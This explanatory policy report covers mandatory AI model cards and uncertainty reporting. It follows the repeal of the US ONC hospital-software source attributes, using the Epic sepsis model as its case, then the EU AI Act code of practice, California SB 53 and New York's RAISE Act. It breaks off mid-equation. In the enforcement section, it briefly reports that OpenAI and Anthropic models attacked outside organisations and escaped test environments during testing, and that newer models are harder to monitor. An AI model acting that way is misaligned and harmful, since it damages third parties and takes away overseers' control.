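Many of the prediction tools in American hospitals come with the software that stores patients' records and fall outside the FDA's device review. They estimate, for example, a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In January 2025 another federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), began requiring makers of certified record software to provide a model card for each predictive tool they supplied. The requirement, which ends on 28 December 2026, is the closest real trial so far of a mandatory AI model card.

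### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known case for such a card involves a sepsis model from Epic, one of the largest makers of hospital record software. The model scored each patient's risk, and hospitals could have it alert staff when the score reached a chosen level. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The table shows the results for alerts at a score of 6 or more.

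| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight of them to find one case.

Researchers usually measure how well such a model ranks patients by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues measured 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64) and also found poor calibration. An error bar on Epic's figure would not have accounted for the difference between Epic's data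 and Michigan's patients. The news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model.

### Why medical statisticians want calibration reported

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives one patient a 40% risk and another 10%. Dividing every risk by ten leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but a doctor who treats patients above 20% would no longer treat the first patient.

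*Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models that predict the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Their AUCs in British patients were almost the same, at 0.771 and 0.776. If treatment started at a 20% risk, the model with the lower AUC would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. The other would have selected 206 because it overestimated risk.

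Medical statisticians often measure calibration with a slope instead of the expected calibration error (ECE). They fit a line that relates the predicted risk $p$ to the actual risk $\pi$, both expressed as the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A perfectly calibrated model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. A slope $b$ below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With $a = 0$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%.

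The slope needs no bins, and it shows the direction of the error. It also helps detect a model that always outputs its average accuracy as its confidence, which would give it a perfect ECE. Nobody can fit a slope to a single repeated value, and if the developer added random variation to hide the repetition, the slope would be close to zero. However, a straight line can miss errors that affect only part of the range. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recommend a full calibration curve, based on at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it.

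TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, sets out what studies of prediction models should report. It lists calibration among the aspects of performance to evaluate, and asks for confidence intervals on performance estimates. It applies to research articles and has no legal force. Studies often omitted calibration before the checklist appeared. Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, an older statistical method. Of these, 64 reported an AUC, but 56 did not address calibration. The review predates TRIPOD+AI, so it cannot show whether the checklist has changed this.

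### What the rule required

ONC's HTI-1 rule became final in January 2024. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page describes the rule's transparency requirements as the first of their kind. Software certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals.

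The model card consisted of "source attributes", which covered a tool's maker and funding, intended use, known risks, training data and maintenance. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a summary from an association of health information professionals, counts 31 attributes for predictive tools and 13 for tools based on published evidence. The table quotes the regulation's attributes for measured validity and fairness, as reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024).

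| Data used | Wording of the attribute | Could a developer leave it blank? |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | "Validity of intervention in test data derived from the same source", and likewise for fairness | No |
| Another source | "Validity of intervention in data external to or from a different source", and likewise for fairness | Yes |
| The hospital's own | "Validity of intervention in local data", and likewise for fairness | Yes |

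None of the 31 attributes mentions calibration or confidence intervals. ONC's *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) confirms that the programme set no requirements for "specific measures of validity or fairness". ONC preferred to let industry, academics and professional associations work out which measures suited each use. A developer could therefore report only an AUC, without a confidence interval.

Under this rule, Epic could have reported its AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, marked the results from other hospitals as unavailable, and complied. After the Michigan study, it would probably have had to add that study's results, because developers had to add external results once they knew of them. Buyers would then have seen an AUC of 0.63 beside Epic's original range, although the card might still have left out calibration.

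Some failures are easier to catch from a plain description than from a performance figure. In a letter to ONC about the later repeal, the California Department of Justice (2026) describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for intensive care programmes. It used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Such a tool could be perfectly calibrated for costs and still fail to identify sick people. The attribute that required developers to describe a tool's output would have given buyers a chance to notice that this one predicted costs.

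Under the rule, developers of health record software had to fill in the attributes only for tools they supplied with that software. For tools that a hospital built itself or bought from another company, developers only had to provide fields that the hospital could fill in.

### The office's case for repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes and a requirement to manage the tools' risks. It gave its reasons in ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), the proposed rule known as HTI-5. One was that an executive order had directed agencies to review actions taken under an earlier, revoked order on AI safety. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the model cards more than six months before the earlier order, but considered the aims of the cards and that order similar. The California Department of Justice replied that an executive order does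 not excuse an agency from justifying its decision.

ONC also argued that the expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 it had estimated that better sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals would use the information to choose more accurate tools. It now found no published research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' choices. The rule's design may have contributed, because a hospital cannot easily choose between two sepsis models if one developer reports an AUC and the other reports sensitivity at a threshold it picked itself.

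Developers complained that they had obligations other companies selling similar AI tools did not. ONC accepted this and said its limited authority prevented it from treating similar technologies alike. A rule for frontier models could draw the same complaint if it applied to the developer of a model but not to companies that build products on it.

The published savings estimates cannot be used to work out the cost of model cards because they include many changes unrelated to AI. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that the proposed certification changes would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. For the final rule, Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports savings of $108.1 million a year. The headline figure of $1.55 billion is the present value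 of those annual savings if they continued forever, discounted at 7% a year.

Even within the rule on predictive tools, some of the burden did not come from the model cards. Developers had to support tools that used any item in a standard set of patient data, including items unlikely to be useful, such as the type of phone number. ONC proposed to shorten that list as well, and could have done so while keeping the cards.

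### Whether anyone read the cards

ONC wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. Its evidence that clinicians lacked the time and technical background to use source attributes came from software developers, who had to pay for the model cards and wanted the requirement removed. The developers' association sent ONC its letter on the subject in April 2025, less than four months after the requirement took effect.

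Public evidence is lacking partly because the rule required developers to make the cards available to "a limited set of identified users" inside the software, but not to publish them. Outsiders therefore could not audit the cards as Reed and colleagues had audited reports on frontier models, or see how often anyone opened one.

ONC did have usage figures for other features. In the same proposal, it cites test results from 2024 in which Epic's customers used one function to reconcile 66 million medications between records. Software can evidently record this kind of activity. The decision-support requirements were also subject to real-world testing, so ONC could have asked developers to count how often users opened a model card.

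The cards could have been useful even if the count of openings was low. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters argued that the main readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams, not bedside clinicians. If a hospital buys ten predictive tools in a year and a committee reads each card once, the software will record only ten openings, but those readings could affect the care of every patient whose data the tools process.

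ONC had also looked for effects of this kind, such as hospitals removing untested algorithms or testing a tool on their own patients, and found no public evidence of them either. Looking for these effects is a fairer test than counting clinicians' clicks, but a year is a short time for a hospital to buy a tool, test it and publish the results.

The California Department of Justice offered evidence of demand for this information. Its inquiry into healthcare algorithms, which began in 2022, found that many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how vendors had built them. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. People may call information important and never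 read it, so the survey does not resolve ONC's doubt. The coalition's own model cards are somewhat better evidence, because 36 health systems had adopted them without a federal requirement.

Nobody has shown how often people read the mandatory cards or whether the cards changed a decision, so the repeal is weak evidence that readers ignore mandated cards in general. It is better evidence that a disclosure rule needs a way to measure whether people use the disclosures, since the rule's supporters had almost no evidence to counter the claim that nobody was reading the cards. A rule for frontier models could require a survey asking customers who buy access which figures they consulted and whether any of those figures affected the purchase.

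### The final rule and what replaces the cards

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that the office had "significantly scaled back" its plans. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but the final rule removed 14, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still removed the model-card requirement. The EHR Association (2026), which represents the software developers, welcomed the rule in general terms and did not mention the cards.

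According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the decision by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. That rule requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use factors such as race, sex or age. The cards had listed several of these inputs, so the California Department of Justice argued that removing the cards would shift work from developers to hospitals.

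Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may have the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small hospital may have neither. The large group could also ask for information the federal rule never required, such as a calibration curve and confidence intervals.

Hospitals can also check a tool against their own records, but smaller ones need longer to collect enough cases. At the Michigan hospital's sepsis rate, it would take about 3,000 stays to collect the 200 cases that Van Calster and colleagues recommend for a calibration curve. The Michigan hospital would have that many stays in about a month, while a hospital with 3,000 stays a year would need a year.

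## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union began to enforce documentation duties that cover frontier models while the United States was withdrawing its model cards for hospital software. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both sets of rules require developers to document test results, mostly for regulators and business customers, but neither mentions calibration.

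### Declared accuracy in high-risk systems

Article 15 requires the maker of a high-risk system to declare "the levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lets the maker choose the metric and does not mention confidence intervals. The word "errors" in the text refers to malfunctions that the system should withstand.

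Article 13 also requires the instructions to cover circumstances that could change the expected accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Where applicable, the instructions must help the buyer interpret the system's output. Annex IV lists the contents of a technical file for the authorities, including the metrics, an explanation of why they suit the system, and signed test reports.

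Suppose hiring software attaches 95% confidence to every recommendation and is right 80% of the time. Its maker could declare an accuracy of 80%, name the metric and satisfy the wording of Article 15 without mentioning the 15-point gap. A regulator could object that buyers cannot interpret the 95% without knowing about the gap, or question whether accuracy alone is a suitable metric. Whether either objection succeeded would depend on how courts read the Act's general phrases.

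The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but create no duties, give the regulator some support. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page refers to "performance metrics", a broader term than accuracy. Mishcon de Reya's longer *Recital 74* text urges makers to inform buyers clearly and without misleading them.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

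Technical standards are one reason for the delay. The Commission's original proposal tied the postponement to whether standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. In 2023 the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the high-risk rules, including one that would help makers declare accuracy levels and metrics. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a maker who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The drafting committee could therefore settle whether a system that displays probabilities needs a calibration test. It would have to turn legal terms into measurable ones, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to do for other parts of Article 15.

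A frontier model is not a high-risk system in itself, but a company that builds a hiring tool on one has to declare the tool's accuracy. It makes sense to measure calibration on the tool, because a model's calibration can change with the questions people ask it.

### Documents for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models, the companies that put them on the market, to keep technical documentation. Annex XI lists what it must contain. Providers of models "with systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, must also describe in detail how they evaluate the model and identify its limitations, including the evaluation results, criteria and metrics. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. None of these provisions requires providers to report error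 bars or probabilities.

| Document | Who receives it | Does it include test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies | Not in the required minimum |
| Summary of training content | The public | No |

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Of these documents, only the summary of training content has to be public. OPI, Greece's copyright organisation, describes the summary as a duty of every provider.

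A company that builds a hiring tool on a model will have to declare the tool's accuracy, but Annex XII's list of what the model's provider must tell the company covers matters such as the model's architecture, licence and input formats. Article 53 also requires the provider to give such companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which they could argue includes how far to trust the model's confidence.

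The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold.

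### What the code requires on uncertainty

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had experts write a more detailed, voluntary code of practice. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) covers models with systemic risk. A company that signs must send the AI Office a Model Report for each such model, explaining the risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. It must also have a framework that describes in general how it manages risk. The table quotes the chapter's main wording on uncertainty.

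| Part of the code | Wording | What a signatory would have to write |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1, forecasts | "underlying assumptions and uncertainties" | When it expects a model to reach the next risk tier, and why |
| Measure 3.4, risk estimates | "estimate the probability and severity of harm" | An estimate for each risk, in numbers or words |
| Measure 4.1, safety margins | "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" | How much room for error it has left |
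| Measure 7.2, reasons for release | "reasonably foreseeable conditions" | What would overturn its justification |
| Measure 7.3, expected use | "explanations of uncertainties and assumptions" | What it does not know about how people will use the model |
| Appendix 3.5, outside testing | "potential additional uncertainty" | How it allowed for the lack of outside evaluators, if it could not find any |

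Under Measure 3.4 of the code, a signatory may estimate a risk by calling it "moderate", by combining "unlikely" with "high" impact, or by giving ranges for the probability and the damage in euros. Anthropic's verbal ratings would be acceptable. Ranges are more informative because they show how unsure the developer is. If a developer put the yearly chance of an incident at 0.1 to 1% and the damage at €1 billion to €10 billion, the expected damage would be between €1 million and €100 million a year. A developer that wrote "unlikely, high impact" could mean either end of that range, and the AI Office could not compare the two reports.

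**Safety margins.** A signatory must define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer sets a tier at 50% correct on a test of 200 questions about weapons, and its model scores 44%. The simple formula gives an error bar of 6.9 points either way, so the upper end is 50.9%, just above the tier. Now suppose outside testers got a score 5 points higher from the previous model than the developer did. If the developer allows for a similar shortfall, the score rises to 49% and the upper end to about 56%. With 1,000 questions, the error bar would shrink to 3.1 points, but the upper end would still be about 52% because a larger test does not correct the shortfall.

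The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify its size. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a template for developers, includes the sample wording "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty". A developer could adopt that phrase without giving a number. The AI Office would then have to ask how large the margin was and what it covered.

The code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties that a margin must allow for. This comes close to requiring a calibration record for the developer's own risk judgements. A developer that had repeatedly judged its safeguards sound and later found gaps would need a wider margin next time.

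Measure 1.1 would produce forecasts for such a record. For each risk with defined tiers, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the AI Office can later check it against what happened. Every signatory must define tiers for weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If ten signatories each gave an 80% range for all four risks, the office would have 40 forecasts to check. The share of ranges that contained the actual date would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and more in practice because the forecasts would tend to be wrong together. That is precise enough to reveal gross overconfidence. But the code does not require signatories to state the probability that the date will fall within their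 range, and nobody can score the range without it.

Appendix 3.1 of the code requires evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". According to the glossary, a developer may demonstrate part of this rigour through "large enough sample sizes" and by "measuring statistical significance and statistical power". These are examples, so a developer could instead point to repeated runs or a close reading of transcripts. The code therefore encourages error bars without strictly requiring them.

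Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Reports often omit it, although it matters a great deal when a developer concludes that a new model is no more dangerous than the last. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each model must answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

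separate questions. For a rise from 50% to 65%, that is roughly 170. With 33 questions, the size of the private biology test in Anthropic's Claude 4 report, the chance of detecting the same rise is only about one in four. A finding of "no significant increase" on such a test would be little reassurance.

A signatory must also give the AI Office all relevant evaluation results, comparisons with human scores where applicable, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues audited in 2025 included an example question.

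### An exemption that depends on measurement error

A signatory can avoid some of this work if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. It then needs no outside evaluators for the risk in question, and it may not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. One condition is that the new model's benchmark scores are no higher than the old model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

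Suppose the old model scores 60% and the new one 63%. If each model answered a separate set of 200 questions, the 95% interval for the new model's gain would run from −6.5 to +12.5 points. With 5,000 questions each, it would run from +1.1 to +4.9 points. A developer that treats any statistically insignificant rise as negligible would qualify with the small test but not the large one, so it would benefit from testing less.

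The code partly addresses this. Developers must allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that a model should be judged by the upper end of the interval. If the largest acceptable rise were 5 points, the new model would pass a test of 5,000 questions but fail one of 200, where the true rise could be as high as 12.5 points. The AI Office could remove the incentive to run small tests by confirming that it reads the condition this way. It would also have to say how large a rise is acceptable.

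### The model's own confidence

The safety chapter does not require developers to measure their models' calibration. It requires evaluations to be "suitably calibrated", but the glossary defines this to mean that their results should be a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test.

The code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" and a "lack of performance reliability" among possible sources of systemic risk. A developer might therefore examine overconfidence if it thought false but confident answers could contribute to, say, a chemical accident. Ordinary overconfidence about tax law or a user's medication would probably fall outside the chapter, which covers only risks that significantly affect the EU market and can spread on a large scale.

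Evaluators working under the code could measure calibration more easily than most outsiders can. Where appropriate, they must receive access to the model's raw outputs, including logits, the numbers a model uses to compute its token probabilities. An evaluator could use these to draw a reliability diagram.

### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

Signatories must give the AI Office the full Model Report by the time they release the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them. The office may allow up to 15 more business days if the signatory acts in good faith and sends an interim report. Signatories generally must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

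Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken safeguards, and the summary need only contain "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment and the safeguards. In the weapons example above, the AI Office could learn that the score was 44%, that its upper end was 56% after allowing for the shortfall, and that the tier began at 50%. The public might learn only that the developer had considered uncertainty and found the risk acceptable.

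The good reasons for keeping parts of a weapons assessment secret apply less to error bars, since a margin of error such as "plus or minus 7 points" would not help anyone build a weapon. A rule could keep the questions confidential and still require the published score to include its sample size and error bars.

### Enforcement by December 2026

Most of the large developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Meta is the developer that publishes calibration figures for itself and its competitors. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list either. Providers that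 do not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The omnibus did not postpone these powers. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

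The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models attacked outside organisations during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act, which exempts research activities, covers models that escape a test environment. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*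 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Commission followed up in November with questions about the number of incidents, changes to the companies' risk assessments, and reports that new models are harder to monitor. None of these questions, as summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), concerns calibration or error bars. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

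### Routes to a calibration requirement

The Commission has several ways to require calibration figures or error bars without asking for a new statute.

| Route | Who would have to comply | Who would see the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | One provider at a time | The Commission |
| Revised code of practice | Signatories | The AI Office, and the public if the summary included them |
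| Delegated act amending Annex XI | The providers that the annex covers | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Providers, unless they show that another method is at least as good | Depends on the duty specified |
| European standard for high-risk systems | Makers that choose to follow it | Buyers, through the instructions |

A request for information would be quickest. The AI Office could ask a provider for its question-by-question results and calculate the error bars itself, correcting for related questions where needed. The Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92, so it could put the same questions to several models and prompt each to state its confidence. The Commission would have to justify either step as necessary for checking compliance or investigating systemic risk, and an interest in calibration for its own sake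 might not be enough.

Revising the code is the most natural way to change the Model Report. The drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years. A review could turn sample sizes and statistical power from examples into requirements with few changes to the text. Signatories have also promised evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond accepted best practice. The AI Office could argue that this standard already includes clustered error bars, and could issue guidance saying so.

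A delegated act would also bind companies that have not signed the code. Article 53 lets the Commission amend Annex XI in light of technological developments, and either the European Parliament or the Council of member states can block the change. The annex already calls for metrics, so an amendment could specify an error bar for every score and a calibration test for factual answers. The public would still not see the results, because Annex XI documents go only to authorities. The Act offers no obvious way to make a frontier developer publish a calibration figure, apart from a revised code.

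Companies would probably object that such a requirement exceeded the law. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act's scope. This objection is weaker for error bars than for calibration on everyday questions, because the Act already requires the evaluations that error bars would accompany, while everyday calibration has little to do with systemic risk. The US administration has also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, so a new European requirement could become part of a trade dispute.

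Civil society groups object that the Commission trusts providers too much. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. A self-reported calibration figure would also require trusting the developer, particularly if the developer chose the test questions.

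Verifying disclosures takes staff, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The drafters of the safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit, and Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). One person with the question-by-question results could recalculate a benchmark's error bars in an afternoon, but finding out whether the developer had left out an unfavourable run would require access to the company's records and people with time to read them.

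## State and federal rules in the United States

Most documents required by the EU AI Act go only to regulators, whereas California requires frontier developers to publish theirs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### What a California report must contain

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model.

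| Developer | Required contents |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Website, a way to make contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use |
| Those with annual revenue above $500 million, in addition | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluation, and other steps taken under the developer's safety framework |

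A system card can serve as the report. The law does not mention calibration or error bars, and it does not require developers to state how uncertain their results are. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but it prescribed no metric or format for test results. The law only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

The law also does not cover calibration on everyday questions. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Overconfident answers about tax or medication would not count, no matter how many people they misled.

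A developer can still bind itself to report error bars. Large developers must publish and comply with a safety framework, which must include a description of how they incorporate national and international standards. If a company's framework promised a 95% interval for every weapons test, leaving one out could lead to a penalty. The company could drop the promise if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might still advise against making the promise, because the company could be penalized for breaking it but not for leaving it out of the framework.

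### When a bare score could mislead

SB 53 prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. Legislators added this exemption and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller ones are subject to the prohibition but not this penalty.

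Whether a score without an error bar could breach the prohibition depends on how one reads these words. The following is analysis, not the view of a court or regulator. If a developer treats 60% on a 50-question weapons test as a warning level, and its model gets 27 questions right (54%), the simple formula gives an error bar of about 14 points either way. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would get 27 or fewer questions right nearly a quarter of the time.

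| Published statement | Does omitting the error bar mislead? |
|---|---|
| "The model answered 27 of 50 questions correctly." | Probably not, because readers can estimate the error themselves |
| "The model scored 54%." | Possibly, if readers would assume a much larger test |
| "The model scored 54%, which shows that it is below our warning level." | Probably, because the test is too small to show this |

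Courts make a similar distinction in securities law. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the main rule against misleading investors, but a half-truth can. In *Omnicare* (2015), it held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if a company leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. By that reasoning, a developer that called a risk "very low" could mislead readers if it hid that its only relevant test had 50 questions. These rulings do not bind a court interpreting SB 53, but lawyers would probably cite them.

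A developer would have a fairly strong defence under the good-faith exemption, because publishing scores without intervals is common. OpenAI did so for its test on 15 simulated networks, and Anthropic for its table of browser attacks. The defence would be weaker if the developer's own statisticians had calculated an interval that crossed the warning level and someone had removed it from the report. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing such risks when they report violations to the attorney general, so the attorney general could learn of the original calculation.

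For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the $1 million penalty is only 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%.

### New York's rulemaking office

The amended RAISE Act is close to California's SB 53. The transparency report items listed in AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, including the release date, languages and types of output, also appear in SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment adopted SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

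New York's attorney general may sue large developers over false statements or failures to report, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The act gives private parties no right to sue, so a customer who relied on a misleading score would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

New York differs in that its RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the office may adopt rules needed to implement the act. It could try to require companies to report the number of questions and a 95% interval beside each risk result, without a new law. A company might object that this adds a duty instead of implementing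 an existing one. A calibration test on ordinary factual questions would be harder to justify, because such questions have little to do with catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules about equivalent federal incident reporting, but not about the contents of transparency reports. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only to the definitions of frontier models and developers.

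### Federal guidance on test results

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes voluntary technical guidance for companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the commerce secretary set up CAISI, and it has no statute of its own.

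In early 2026, NIST published a draft (AI 800-2) on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests, which recommends that evaluators quantify the uncertainty in their results. It also published a report (AI 800-3) on how to do this with statistical models. Both documents deal with statistical error in test results, not calibration.

The report distinguishes a model's accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider pool of similar questions. One method it describes is a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance $p_{ij}$ that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows

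$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j, \qquad d_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2),$$

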